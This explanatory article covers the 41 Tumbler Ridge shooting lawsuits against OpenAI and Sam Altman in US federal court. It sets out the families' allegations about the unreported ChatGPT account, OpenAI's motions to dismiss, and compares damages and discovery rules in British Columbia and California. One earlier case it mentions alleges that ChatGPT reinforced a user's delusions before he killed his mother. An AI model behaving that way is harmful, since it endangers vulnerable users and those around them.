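# The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI in US federal court: why Canadian families sued in San Francisco

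## What happened at Tumbler Ridge, and who is suing OpenAI in San Francisco?

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are 41 civil cases in the US federal court in San Francisco against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They arise from a mass shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. The plaintiffs are relatives of the dead, survivors, school staff, the provincial government and the local school district. They allege that OpenAI identified the shooter as dangerous from her ChatGPT conversations eight months before the shooting, and closed her account without telling the police. OpenAI agrees that it closed the account and did not call the police, but argues that the law did not require it to call them. No court has yet tested the allegations.

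### The shooting and the ChatGPT account

According to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home. She then went to her former school, Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant before killing herself. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) gives a total of nine dead, including the shooter, while most other reports count only her eight victims. Reports differ more on the number of injured. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, gives around two dozen, while The New York Times (2026) wrote that the shooter hit two other students. The larger figure may include people who were not shot.

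Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account, but said it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

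O'Leary also told the minister that the threshold had since changed. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the criteria recognize that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, a means and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules if it found it today. The plaintiffs can rely heavily on that statement, but it describes a later company policy and doesn't establish whether the law required a report when the earlier one applied.

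Van Rootselaar then used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but according to O'Leary, the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. The families' lawyers deny that she evaded the company's safeguards. *Families of shooting victims file suit*, in the town's newspaper, Tumbler Ridge Lines, quotes a press release in which they allege that OpenAI emails banned users to say they can open a new account with the same address after 30 days. They also say that a public OpenAI document tells anyone unwilling to wait to sign up immediately with a different address. If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to present the second account as an evasion. That would not by itself prove that anyone at the company knew she had returned, and OpenAI maintains that nobody did.

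On 24 April a local newspaper published an open letter in which Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived the shooting with catastrophic injuries, responded in a statement through her lawyers, carried by the Ontario news site Barrie 360: "It is empty, soulless, and lacks any human warmth." Her daughter's lawsuit was among the first seven, which were filed in the court in San Francisco on 29 April.

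### The first seven suits

An American civil case begins with a complaint, in which plaintiffs allege facts, give legal grounds for holding the defendant responsible, and set out what they want the court to order. A complaint is not evidence. Lawyers may include claims they believe but cannot yet prove, and they usually mark these with the phrase "on information and belief".

The families filed their complaints in the United States District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco, where OpenAI has its offices. District courts are the trial courts of the federal system, which is separate from the state courts. Cases start there, and if they go to trial, witnesses testify and a jury decides the facts.

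Two law firms act for the families. Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, of Vancouver, represented Gebala first and sued OpenAI for her, her mother and her sister in a British Columbia court in March. In an open letter to the town on 10 March, two of the firm's lawyers, John Rice and Mallory Hogan, invited other residents to consider suing in the province too. They hoped to persuade its courts to make new law for the relatives of people killed in mass shootings. Within seven weeks, the firm had begun working with Edelson PC, a Chicago firm that specialises in suing technology companies, and Gebala had dropped her Canadian case to sue in California instead. CP24's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reported that the lawyers' reasons included Canadian caps on damages for pain and suffering.

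Jay Edelson, the lead attorney in the Tumbler Ridge cases, heads Edelson PC, which had already sued OpenAI over other deaths. In August 2025, the firm sued on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That December, it sued on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced.

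Of the first seven suits, six are wrongful-death cases and one is a personal-injury case, brought by Gebala. The six concern Zoey Benoit, Abel Mwansa, Ticaria Lampert, Ezekiel Schofield, Kylie Smith and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, who were all the people the shooter killed at the school. None of the seven concerns the two relatives she killed at home. News reports differ on how to classify the suits. Narcity's *Lawsuits depict details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) described all seven as wrongful-death suits, even though it listed Gebala, who is alive, among the plaintiffs. Edelson PC (2026) accurately calls them "wrongful death and personal injury" cases. The difference matters legally because Gebala is suing for harm to herself, whereas a wrongful-death claim belongs to surviving relatives and covers what they lost through the death.

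The suits name four defendants: Altman personally and three companies in the OpenAI group, which press reports shorten to "OpenAI". Mark Stacey's complaint, case number 3:26-cv-03701, can stand for the others. Stacey is the widower of Aviugana-Durand, the educational assistant. The causes of action in the April complaints, meaning the separate legal grounds on which the plaintiffs rely, are these:

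- negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which here includes the failure to warn the authorities;
- wrongful death;
- aiding and abetting, the allegation that the defendants knowingly helped the shooter;
- product liability, which treats ChatGPT as a defective product and holds its maker responsible for the harm it caused;
- breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

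The April plaintiffs asked for an unspecified sum of money and a court order making OpenAI overhaul its safety practices, with rules on when it must refer a user to the police.

### The dispute over OpenAI's reviewers

Much of the case against OpenAI depends on what happened inside the company in June 2025, and the plaintiffs' account of it has grown more detailed with each round of filings. In April they alleged that members of a safety team had judged the shooter a credible and imminent threat and recommended contacting the police, but that Altman and other leaders overruled them. They alleged that the leaders did so because reporting one such user would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT, and might have endangered a stock market flotation that could value OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion. Reuters noted that the complaint it examined cited a February *Wall Street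 Journal* article about the company's internal discussions, so the families were then relying at least partly on a newspaper for what they knew about the review.

By November, the plaintiffs alleged that two of the employees who examined the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible danger of serious violence and urged the company to alert the authorities in Canada (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Early reports referred to a "team" or "team members", which could suggest that all the reviewers agreed. In her letter to the minister, O'Leary gave only the company's conclusion and did not say whether any reviewer had disagreed with it.

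The September complaints added allegations about Chris Lehane, the veteran political strategist who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy. According to Bond, the new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that the global affairs team overruled it. Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school, alleges on information and belief that the decision was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. None of the suits names Lehane as a defendant.

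OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political or public relations considerations play no part in their work. His denial directly contradicts the claim about Lehane, and internal emails and review notes could probably resolve the dispute. In the remarks Bond quoted, Kwon responded to the claims about Lehane and about motive, but did not deny that reviewers had recommended a referral. Rice has said that the new plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision.

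### From seven suits to 41

On the day of the first filings, Edelson promised more than two dozen further cases, in waves over the following weeks. The next wave came four months later. In the meantime, the two sides tried mediation without success. In mediation, a neutral outsider helps the parties negotiate a settlement but cannot impose one. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said on 3 September that OpenAI had walked away from the process. He called this inexcusable and disgraceful, and blamed the company for the suits that followed.

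The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) contains no direct reply from OpenAI, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In a social media post that week, Kwon wrote that the company was approaching the litigation with respect for the families and would "continue to engage in good faith", but the quoted part does not address how the talks ended. Eby has a stake in the dispute, which is relevant to weighing his account. In the same remarks, he announced that the province intended to join the litigation, provided this did not interfere with the families' own cases.

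The new wave of 30 complaints came on 2 September and brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Six of the first seven suits were about a death, but the new plaintiffs are students, teachers and a principal who were in the school during the attack. Rice called them eyewitnesses to violence and emergency life-saving efforts "rarely seen outside of a theatre of war", according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). They ask for compensation and for "historic" punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish and deter a defendant.

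Like the families, British Columbia sued in California, filing its suit on 21 September. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had first said in July that legal action was coming (AFP, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*, 2026). She confirmed the filing in a statement that Mall published the same day (*B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). The local school district also sued. These two suits and the 37 earlier ones make 39, and two more bring the total to the 41 that McIntyre reported on 19 November.

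OpenAI has responded with motions to dismiss, which are requests that the judge end a case before hearing evidence. It had filed dozens of them by 18 September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). In such a motion, a defendant can argue that the case belongs in another court, and OpenAI has argued that British Columbia is the more appropriate place. A defendant can also argue that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge then provisionally accepts the plaintiff's version of the facts and considers only the law. OpenAI could therefore win on either ground without anyone deciding what its reviewers recommended in June 2025.

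On 18 November OpenAI and Altman made the second kind of argument against all 41 suits. They contend that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. They also deny that they had a duty to warn, which is a legal obligation to alert a potential victim or the police to a danger someone else poses. American courts do not usually hold one person liable for another's violence, so the plaintiffs need a recognised exception. Stacey had proposed one in a filing of 29 October, relying on a California case which established that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.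 They are also trying to prevent the release of the thousands of messages the shooter exchanged with ChatGPT.

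## What could the families recover in British Columbia, and what in California?

Gebala's family had filed their earlier Canadian suit in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's main trial court, on 9 March, the day before Fortune published *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). According to Mach's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without enough safety testing, put user engagement ahead of safety and failed to report the shooter to the police. The plaintiffs withdrew the Canadian suit. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* described it as "severed", a word lawyers normally use for splitting one case into several.

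The lawyers gave mostly financial reasons for the move. In a statement quoted in CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Rice's firm said that Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and that the largest punitive award in the country's history was C$1.5 million. It added that the estates of the murdered children cannot claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia, and that in most cases their relatives cannot recover anything either. Rice also told Global News that when it comes to condemning and discouraging corporate wrongdoing, "a Canadian court can't do that for a company of this size". Edelson said he expects the case to move faster in California because the witnesses are there.

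The firm is right that a bereaved parent can expect far more under California law. But it overstates the bar on recovery by estates and understates Canada's record of punitive damages. The gap is also proportionally much smaller for Gebala, whose largest losses are not capped in either place. The comparison assumes that a San Francisco court would apply California's rules on damages, which is a separate choice-of-law question. According to Weichel, OpenAI describes the issues in its motions as ones of British Columbia law.

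### A child's death under British Columbia law

Under the common law that Canada and the United States inherited from England, nobody could sue over another person's death. Legislatures began changing this by statute in the 1840s. British Columbia's current statute, the *Family Compensation Act* (1996), allows a claim for the benefit of the dead person's spouse, parents and children. Grandparents and stepparents count as parents, but brothers and sisters have no claim. The court may award "damages proportioned to the injury resulting from the death", along with medical and funeral expenses.

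Canadian courts have long held that relatives can recover only pecuniary loss, meaning loss with a financial value. That limit is not in the statute's wording. Judges added it, following an 1852 English decision on a similar statute.

The Supreme Court of British Columbia's decision in *James v. Gillis* (2011) illustrates the rule. Secret James, a 36-year-old mother of three, died in a road accident in 2006. The judge wrote that the law "does not attempt to compensate her family for their immeasurable loss" and then assessed what her death had cost each of them. Her father received C$7,500 for the lodging and meals she used to give him when he worked summers at a mine near her home, and for the help she might have given him in old age. Her mother received C$5,000 for expected help and C$7,500 for the guidance her daughter used to give her by telephone. The judge called the economic awards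 to the parents "nominal".

James's former partner received more, C$75,300, even after the judge cut the figures heavily because the relationship was unstable and the partner had since found someone new. Most of the award was for housework she would have done. Mark Stacey would therefore probably have a more substantial claim in British Columbia than the Tumbler Ridge parents, because his wife had a job and presumably helped run their household.

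Relatives can recover even if they did not depend on the dead person, as long as they had a reasonable expectation of some financial benefit if the person had lived. That test is a little more generous than campaigners for reform often suggest when they say, as Mach does, that relatives recover only if the dead person was a breadwinner. A parent could therefore try to prove that a child would have helped to support them in old age, and evidence of a family's customs might strengthen the claim. But with a 12-year-old, the judge would have to estimate payments that might have begun 30 or 40 years later, and reduce them for the chance that they would never have come. Children of that age also don't usually give their parents the kind of guidance for which Sandi James received C$7,500.

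Relatives in British Columbia cannot recover punitive damages to make up the difference. The province's Court of Appeal held in 1999 that such damages are not "proportioned to the injury" and that nothing in the statute authorises them.

Much of this is peculiar to British Columbia. According to the BC Wrongful Death Law Reform Society's *'Wrongful Death Accountability Act' Briefing Note* (2021), nine other provinces and the Yukon allow money for lost love, guidance and companionship, and Alberta, Saskatchewan and New Brunswick also allow punitive damages for a death. The society, which campaigns to change the law, complains that in British Columbia it is "cheaper for a defendant to kill someone than to merely injure them". It has an interest in making the province look like an outlier, but anyone can check its list of what other provinces allow against the statutes.

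Members of the provincial legislature have tried to change this. One bill would have given a dead child's parents C$75,000 between them for grief and lost companionship, without requiring evidence of loss. Another, introduced in 2024, would have allowed siblings to claim and widened the damages available. Neither change was in the Act as of May 2025. Even C$75,000 would have been small compared with what California juries award.

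A death can also give rise to a survival claim, which the dead person could have brought and the estate carries on. It is legally distinct from the relatives' own claim, and it is what the firm means when it says estates "are not permitted to bring claims" against OpenAI. In *Richard v. British Columbia* (2014), the judge explained that the Wills, Estates and Succession Act bars an estate from recovering damages for non-pecuniary loss, including pain and suffering. The Act also bars the estate from recovering what the person would have earned after death.

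So an estate may sue, but a child's estate can recover almost nothing. If a child lived for some hours and someone had to pay for treatment, the estate could claim that cost. It is less clear whether the estate could also claim punitive damages, since they do not compensate for a loss. A judge who allowed the claim would still have to justify a large punitive award alongside almost no compensation.

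### The Canadian cap on pain and suffering

Gebala is alive, so neither the Family Compensation Act nor the limits on estates apply to her. Her damages are instead restricted by a rule that the Supreme Court of Canada set in *Andrews v. Grand & Toy* (1978) and two other decisions announced the same day. A traffic accident left James Andrews quadriplegic at 21. In the other two cases, a teenager from Prince George, British Columbia, broke his neck in a school gym class, and a small child suffered brain damage when a car hit her.

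The court called for full compensation for the cost of such a person's future care, and it restored an award that let Andrews live at home, although an institution would have cost about a quarter as much. Lost earning capacity also had to be compensated. But the court limited non-pecuniary damages, the money for pain, lost abilities and lost enjoyment of life, to C$100,000 in all but exceptional cases. The judges reasoned that no sum can restore a lost faculty and no market exists to price one, so the money can only buy some substitute comfort. They also worried that ever larger awards would burden society, and they pointed to the United States as a warning.

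Later courts have adjusted the figure for inflation. Rice puts it at roughly C$475,000 as of July 2026, according to Mach. Courts award that maximum only for the worst injuries.

Canadian courts have refused to apply the cap to defamation, and in 1996 British Columbia's Court of Appeal refused to apply it to sexual assault, because the reasons for the cap concern accidents and medical negligence. Gebala's lawyers could have argued that a deliberate shooting should be exempt too. But OpenAI did not carry out the shooting, and the claim the lawyers filed in March was for negligence, the kind of claim the Supreme Court of Canada had in mind when it set the cap in 1978.

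Her mother and sister would have had more trouble recovering damages. The province's Court of Appeal ruled in 1990, in a decision quoted in *Family Compensation Damages Limited to Wrongful Death*, that relatives can receive compensation for a lost family relationship only if the injured person dies, even where the victim has severe brain damage. But the injured child's own award can include money for the care her family gives her, and a relative who develops a mental injury may have a separate claim. California's Supreme Court likewise decided in 1977 that parents cannot recover for the lost companionship of a child who is badly injured but alive.

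### Is C$1.5 million the Canadian record?

Canadian courts may also award punitive damages, and the leading case is *Whiten v. Pilot* (2002). An Ontario family's house had burned down, and their insurer accused them of arson although the fire chief and the insurer's own first investigators found no sign of it. A jury awarded C$1 million in punitive damages. An appeal court cut this to C$100,000, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored the full amount.

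The court set no maximum and rejected any fixed ratio between punitive and compensatory damages. It asked whether the misconduct departed markedly from ordinary standards of decency, and whether compensation and any other penalties had already punished it enough. If they had not, a judge or jury could add only as much as was needed to punish, deter and denounce. The defendant's wealth counts only in certain situations, such as when a smaller award would fail to deter a rich defendant. Rice says something similar about OpenAI.

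No rule prevents a Canadian court from making a larger award, so when Rice says that one "can't" deter a company of this size, he is describing how Canadian judges behave. He seems to accept this, since he told Mach that the judiciary should become less conservative about punitive damages. His prediction about the likely amounts is still reasonable. He points out that even ten times the supposed record would be C$15 million, and OpenAI raised more than US$100 billion in its latest funding round.

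The firm's figure for the record is wrong. In 2015 a Quebec judge ordered three tobacco companies to pay C$131 million in punitive damages, almost 90 times that figure, in a class action for addicted smokers. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the punitive damages in 2019.

But the tobacco award is a weak precedent for Tumbler Ridge. It covered about 900,000 people, so it came to less than C$150 each. It also rested on Quebec's consumer and human rights statutes and its Civil Code, under which judges consider the defendant's financial position. Courts in British Columbia instead follow the common law and *Whiten*.

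A defensible version of the claim is that C$1.5 million is about the most a single plaintiff has kept after an appeal in common-law Canada. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld that amount in 2023 for a woman whose disability insurer had wrongly cut off her benefits. A federal judge once awarded C$15 million, the same figure as in Rice's hypothetical, in a patent dispute, but an appeal court set the award aside in 1996.

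### A child's death under California law

California also has a wrongful death statute, and its wording on damages is as open-ended as British Columbia's. Under section 377.60 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, if the person who died had no spouse or children, whoever would inherit without a will may sue. For a 12-year-old, that means the parents. Section 377.61 allows them to recover whatever damages "under all the circumstances of the case, may be just".

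California judges read this broadly. A jury may compensate parents for the loss of a child's love, companionship, comfort, affection and moral support, and for funeral costs and the financial help they expected from the child, but not for grief. The distinction is hard to apply to a parent who has lost a child, but judges instruct juries on it, and a lawyer who openly asks for money for sorrow risks a challenge to the award on appeal.

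California has no general cap on such awards. Christopher Robinette, a law professor in Los Angeles, told CFJC Today that medical malpractice is the exception, and that foreign citizens quite often sue in California because damages tend to be higher there. Mach gives the malpractice cap as US$250,000, but the legislature has raised it in steps since 2023, and in 2026 it is US$470,000 for an injury and US$650,000 for a death. The cap protects only licensed healthcare providers, so Stacey's argument that ChatGPT acted like a therapist should not trigger it, since OpenAI itself insists that it holds no such licence.

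The statutes are similar, but the amounts awarded under them can differ widely. In 1997 a California jury held the former football player O. J. Simpson liable for killing Ronald Goldman, who was 25, and awarded Goldman's parents US$8.5 million. An appeal court upheld the sum in 2001. In British Columbia, James's parents received C$20,000 between them for the death of their 36-year-old daughter, plus funeral and related expenses. The Goldman award was one jury's verdict in a notorious murder case and may not be typical.

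California treats survival claims more generously too. Section 377.34 covers what the dead person lost before death, and until 2022 it excluded pain and suffering, much as the law in British Columbia does. The legislature then lifted the exclusion for suits filed from 2022 to the end of 2025, and in 2025 it extended that period to suits filed before 2030. The Tumbler Ridge families sued a few months after the original deadline, so the extension allows the estates to claim for what the victims suffered between being shot and dying. The amount will depend on how long each victim survived and whether they were conscious.

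### Sharing the blame with the shooter

One Californian rule strongly favours OpenAI, and the lawyers don't mention it in their public explanations. Voters passed a measure in 1986 that makes each defendant responsible for non-pecuniary damages only in proportion to its share of the fault. A jury would have to divide the blame among everyone who contributed to the harm, including the shooter, Van Rootselaar, who has no fortune from which to pay her share.

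In a 1991 case, a man who was attacked outside a California bar sued its owner for poor security. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim, so the bar had to pay only 20% of the damages for pain and suffering. OpenAI would surely ask the jury to divide fault in a similar way, and its share might well be smaller than the bar's, since it had no premises in Tumbler Ridge and no contact with the victims.

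The plaintiffs might prevent OpenAI from using the rule if they convince a jury that the company knowingly aided the shooting, though that is much harder to prove than carelessness. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a defendant who commits an intentional wrong cannot use the rule to reduce what it owes.

For bills and lost income, California lets an innocent plaintiff collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer. British Columbia generally allows this for all compensation, including the capped sum for pain and suffering. Comparing only the caps therefore makes California look better for plaintiffs than it is.

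### Punitive damages and the US Constitution

According to Global News, the April complaints liken OpenAI's leaders to those of Ford, who kept selling the Pinto in the 1970s after engineers had warned about its fuel tank. The main Pinto judgment also shows how punitive damages work in California. A Pinto stalled on a motorway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The jury awarded Grimshaw about US$2.5 million in compensation and US$125 million in punitive damages. Gray's family received only compensation, because California's wrongful-death statute does not allow relatives to claim punitive damages. The trial judge cut Grimshaw's punitive award to US$3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the result in 1981.

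A bereaved family can get around this limit by adding a survival claim. Section 377.34 expressly allows any punitive damages the victim could have recovered if they had lived. The victim must have suffered some loss before death, but it can be tiny. In the Simpson case, the jury awarded only a token sum for damaged clothing on the survival claims, but added US$25 million in punitive damages. The money goes to the estate, and a child's parents normally inherit it.

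To win punitive damages, plaintiffs must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That is a stricter standard than the one for compensation. Malice can include a despicable and conscious disregard for other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, a director or a manager with real power over policy must have taken part in the misconduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. A large sum may therefore depend on who overruled OpenAI's reviewers. The companies probably owe no punitive damages if a junior employee misjudged the account, but they might if Altman made or ratified a decision to stay silent to protect the company's image, as the plaintiffs allege.

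The US Constitution limits the amount of punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that a grossly excessive award violates the defendant's right to due process, and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court struck down US$145 million in punitive damages on US$1 million of compensation. It wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will survive, and that the limit may be about one to one where the compensation is substantial. It also held that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an award that is otherwise too large.

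In 2007 the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people who are not part of the case. Because there are 41 separate suits, the jury in Gebala's case could not punish OpenAI for the deaths of her schoolmates, although it could consider the danger to others when judging how bad the conduct was.

American juries have made punitive awards in the billions, as Mach notes, but plaintiffs rarely collect that much. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury awarded a smoker US$28 billion against Philip Morris. The judge reduced this to US$28 million, and after an appeal and a second trial the final figure was US$13.8 million, which is still several times the most any single Canadian plaintiff has kept.

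### Two examples

Suppose that a 12-year-old dies in the shooting and that OpenAI is legally responsible. A California jury assigns OpenAI 20% of the fault, as in the bar case, and values the parent's lost companionship at C$10 million. These figures are invented to show how the real rules work, and all amounts are in Canadian dollars for simplicity.

| Parent of a child who was killed | British Columbia | California |
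|---|---|---|
| Funeral costs | C$15,000 | C$15,000 |
| Expected financial help | C$10,000 | C$10,000 |
| Lost companionship | nothing | C$2 million (20% of C$10 million) |
| Child's pain before death | nothing | 20% of the jury's figure, through the estate |
| Punitive damages | none for the parent | possible, through the estate |

The parent would receive C$25,000 under British Columbia law and at least C$2 million under California law. The firm's statement that most such parents cannot recover "any recompense" in British Columbia is therefore not literally true, but the amount is small. A lawyer would also have reason to hesitate to bring the case there, since expert witnesses alone could cost more than the claim is worth.

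Now suppose that the child survives with a lifelong brain injury. She needs care costing C$300,000 a year for 60 years, and loses earnings of C$60,000 a year from the age of 20 to 65. A court awards a lump sum that she can invest, so it discounts future payments to their present value. Since 2014, British Columbia has prescribed discount rates of 2% a year for care and 1.5% for earnings. At 2%, 60 annual payments are worth about 34.8 times one payment, so the award for care is C$10.4 million. The award for lost earnings is about C$1.7 million. A Californian court would hear economists on the right rate, but this example uses the same rates for both places. Suppose the Californian jury also values her pain and lost enjoyment of life at C$50 million.

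| Child with a lifelong brain injury | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Future care | C$10.4 million | C$10.4 million |
| Lost earnings | C$1.7 million | C$1.7 million |
| Pain and lost enjoyment of life | C$475,000 (the cap) | C$10 million (20% of C$50 million) |
| Total compensation | about C$12.6 million | about C$22 million |
| Punitive damages | possible, in practice small | possible, within constitutional limits |

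The injured child could still recover a substantial sum in British Columbia, because nearly all of her award there is for care and earnings, which the 1978 decisions left uncapped. In one row of the table she receives more than twice as much in California, but only if the jury is generous. If OpenAI bore 20% of the fault, the jury would have to value her suffering at nearly C$2.4 million before OpenAI owed her more for it than the Canadian cap. Most Californian juries would probably exceed that figure for a catastrophic injury to a child, but her recovery there depends as much on how fault is divided as on the absence of a cap.

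British Columbia's health plan pays for much of Gebala's treatment, and a provincial statute lets the government recover those costs from a wrongdoer, so part of what a defendant pays for care may go to the province. Rice suggested to Mach that universal healthcare helps explain why Canadian awards are lower.

### "At least a billion dollars"

On the day of the first filings, Edelson said it was "hard to imagine that we won't ask for at least a billion dollars", according to Global News. CFJC Today quoted him making the same point with Gebala as his example, although its headline attributed the sum to the families together. It is unclear which he meant. US$1 billion divided among all 41 suits is about US$24 million each, which is high but imaginable for California, though the full sum would be extraordinary for Gebala alone.

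A US$1 billion award would be extraordinary under the constitutional limits on punitive damages. If punitive damages equalled compensation, the jury would have to award US$500 million in compensation to reach that total. If they were nine times compensation, close to the most that the Supreme Court's guidance normally allows, it would still have to award US$100 million. The brain-injured child in the example received about C$22 million in compensation, which would give a total of C$44 million at the lower ratio and C$220 million at the higher. To reach US$1 billion, a jury would have to put a far greater value on her suffering or blame OpenAI for much more of it, and the judges who reviewed the verdict would have to uphold it.

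Edelson was describing only what he would ask a jury for, and he conceded that a billion dollars would not make "a big dent" in OpenAI's finances. That amount is about 0.12% of the US$852 billion valuation the company reported in March. He told CFJC Today that his main goal is to get a dangerous product off the market, which damages cannot do directly under British Columbia or California law.

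## What else does American litigation give an injured plaintiff?

Besides money, the plaintiffs want every internal OpenAI document on the decision not to call the police, according to Rice. American courts give plaintiffs unusually strong tools for getting such documents and for questioning the people who wrote them. Suing in San Francisco also gives the plaintiffs a right to a jury and avoids a Canadian rule under which a losing plaintiff pays part of the winner's legal bill. It offers little advantage in keeping court files unsealed, because Canadian law on sealing is about as open as American law.

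### Questioning OpenAI's employees under oath

Discovery is the stage before trial at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiffs need it because they do not know exactly who made the decision they are suing over. The April complaints did not identify the leaders who allegedly acted with Altman, and Rushlow's complaint in September blamed either Lehane or someone under him. Such allegations are enough to start a lawsuit, but the plaintiffs will need evidence at trial. The names also matter for punitive damages, which require proof that someone senior was involved.

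The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern civil cases in every US district court. They let a party demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence, including emails, internal chat messages and review notes, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. Lawyers can also take depositions, in which they question a witness under oath before trial and a court reporter records the answers. The equivalent under British Columbia's Supreme Court Civil Rules is an examination for discovery.

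| | Federal court in San Francisco | Supreme Court of British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses from a company | up to 10 depositions per side, more with the judge's permission | one representative of each company, more with the judge's permission |
| Time | one day of 7 hours per witness | 7 hours, unless the witness agrees to more or a judge orders it |
| Documents | anything relevant and proportionate, on request | first, documents that could prove or disprove a material fact; then a wider set on demand |
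| Written questions | 25 to each opposing party | only by consent or with the judge's permission |
| Witnesses who belong to neither side | by subpoena | by court order, usually after the witness has refused to give a statement, for up to 3 hours |

American and British Columbia courts have fairly similar rules on documents but differ much more on witnesses. A British Columbia judge could also order OpenAI to produce the June 2025 emails, and the company would have to list the relevant ones without waiting for a request.

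The federal limit of ten depositions would allow the plaintiffs to question Lehane, Kwon, Altman, the two employees who allegedly urged a referral, and the manager who received their advice. In British Columbia they could examine one representative from each of the three OpenAI companies, and Altman if they sued him personally. The plaintiffs could choose the representatives, so OpenAI could not send someone who had never seen the account. Each representative must also find out what the company knows, and the plaintiffs can use the answers against the company at trial. But to question a second person from the same company, they would have to persuade a judge, normally by showing that the first had not given satisfactory answers.

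The federal rules also let a plaintiff give a company a list of topics and require it to send someone prepared to answer questions about them on its behalf. Lawyers call this a 30(b)(6) deposition, after the rule that provides for it, and it counts as only one deposition toward the limit of ten. It is useful when a plaintiff does not yet know which employee to question.

Under the apex doctrine, federal judges in California can refuse to let lawyers question a company's top officers if the officers have no unique first-hand knowledge or the lawyers have not tried easier sources first. Altman would have difficulty relying on the doctrine because he is a defendant and the plaintiffs allege that he personally approved the decision. Lehane is a senior OpenAI officer but not a defendant. OpenAI denies that he was involved, which gives the plaintiffs an obvious reason to question him but also allows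 OpenAI to argue that he knows nothing useful.

Privilege may be a bigger obstacle. Both countries protect confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for legal advice. Kwon has said that OpenAI's investigators and its legal department both report to him, so some of the messages from June 2025 probably went to or from lawyers. OpenAI could withhold messages in which employees sought legal advice or lawyers gave it. It could not hide an underlying fact, such as the date a reviewer read the conversations, by telling a lawyer about it.

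### How discovery has worked against OpenAI elsewhere

OpenAI's copyright dispute with newspapers and authors in New York gives some idea of how much material an American court may order the company to hand over. OpenAI had offered to search a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January, a district judge upheld an order that it produce the whole sample, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

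*New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more output logs and parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal. The journal had come to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. A private journal could show what an executive thought about the shooter's account, if any executive wrote about it.

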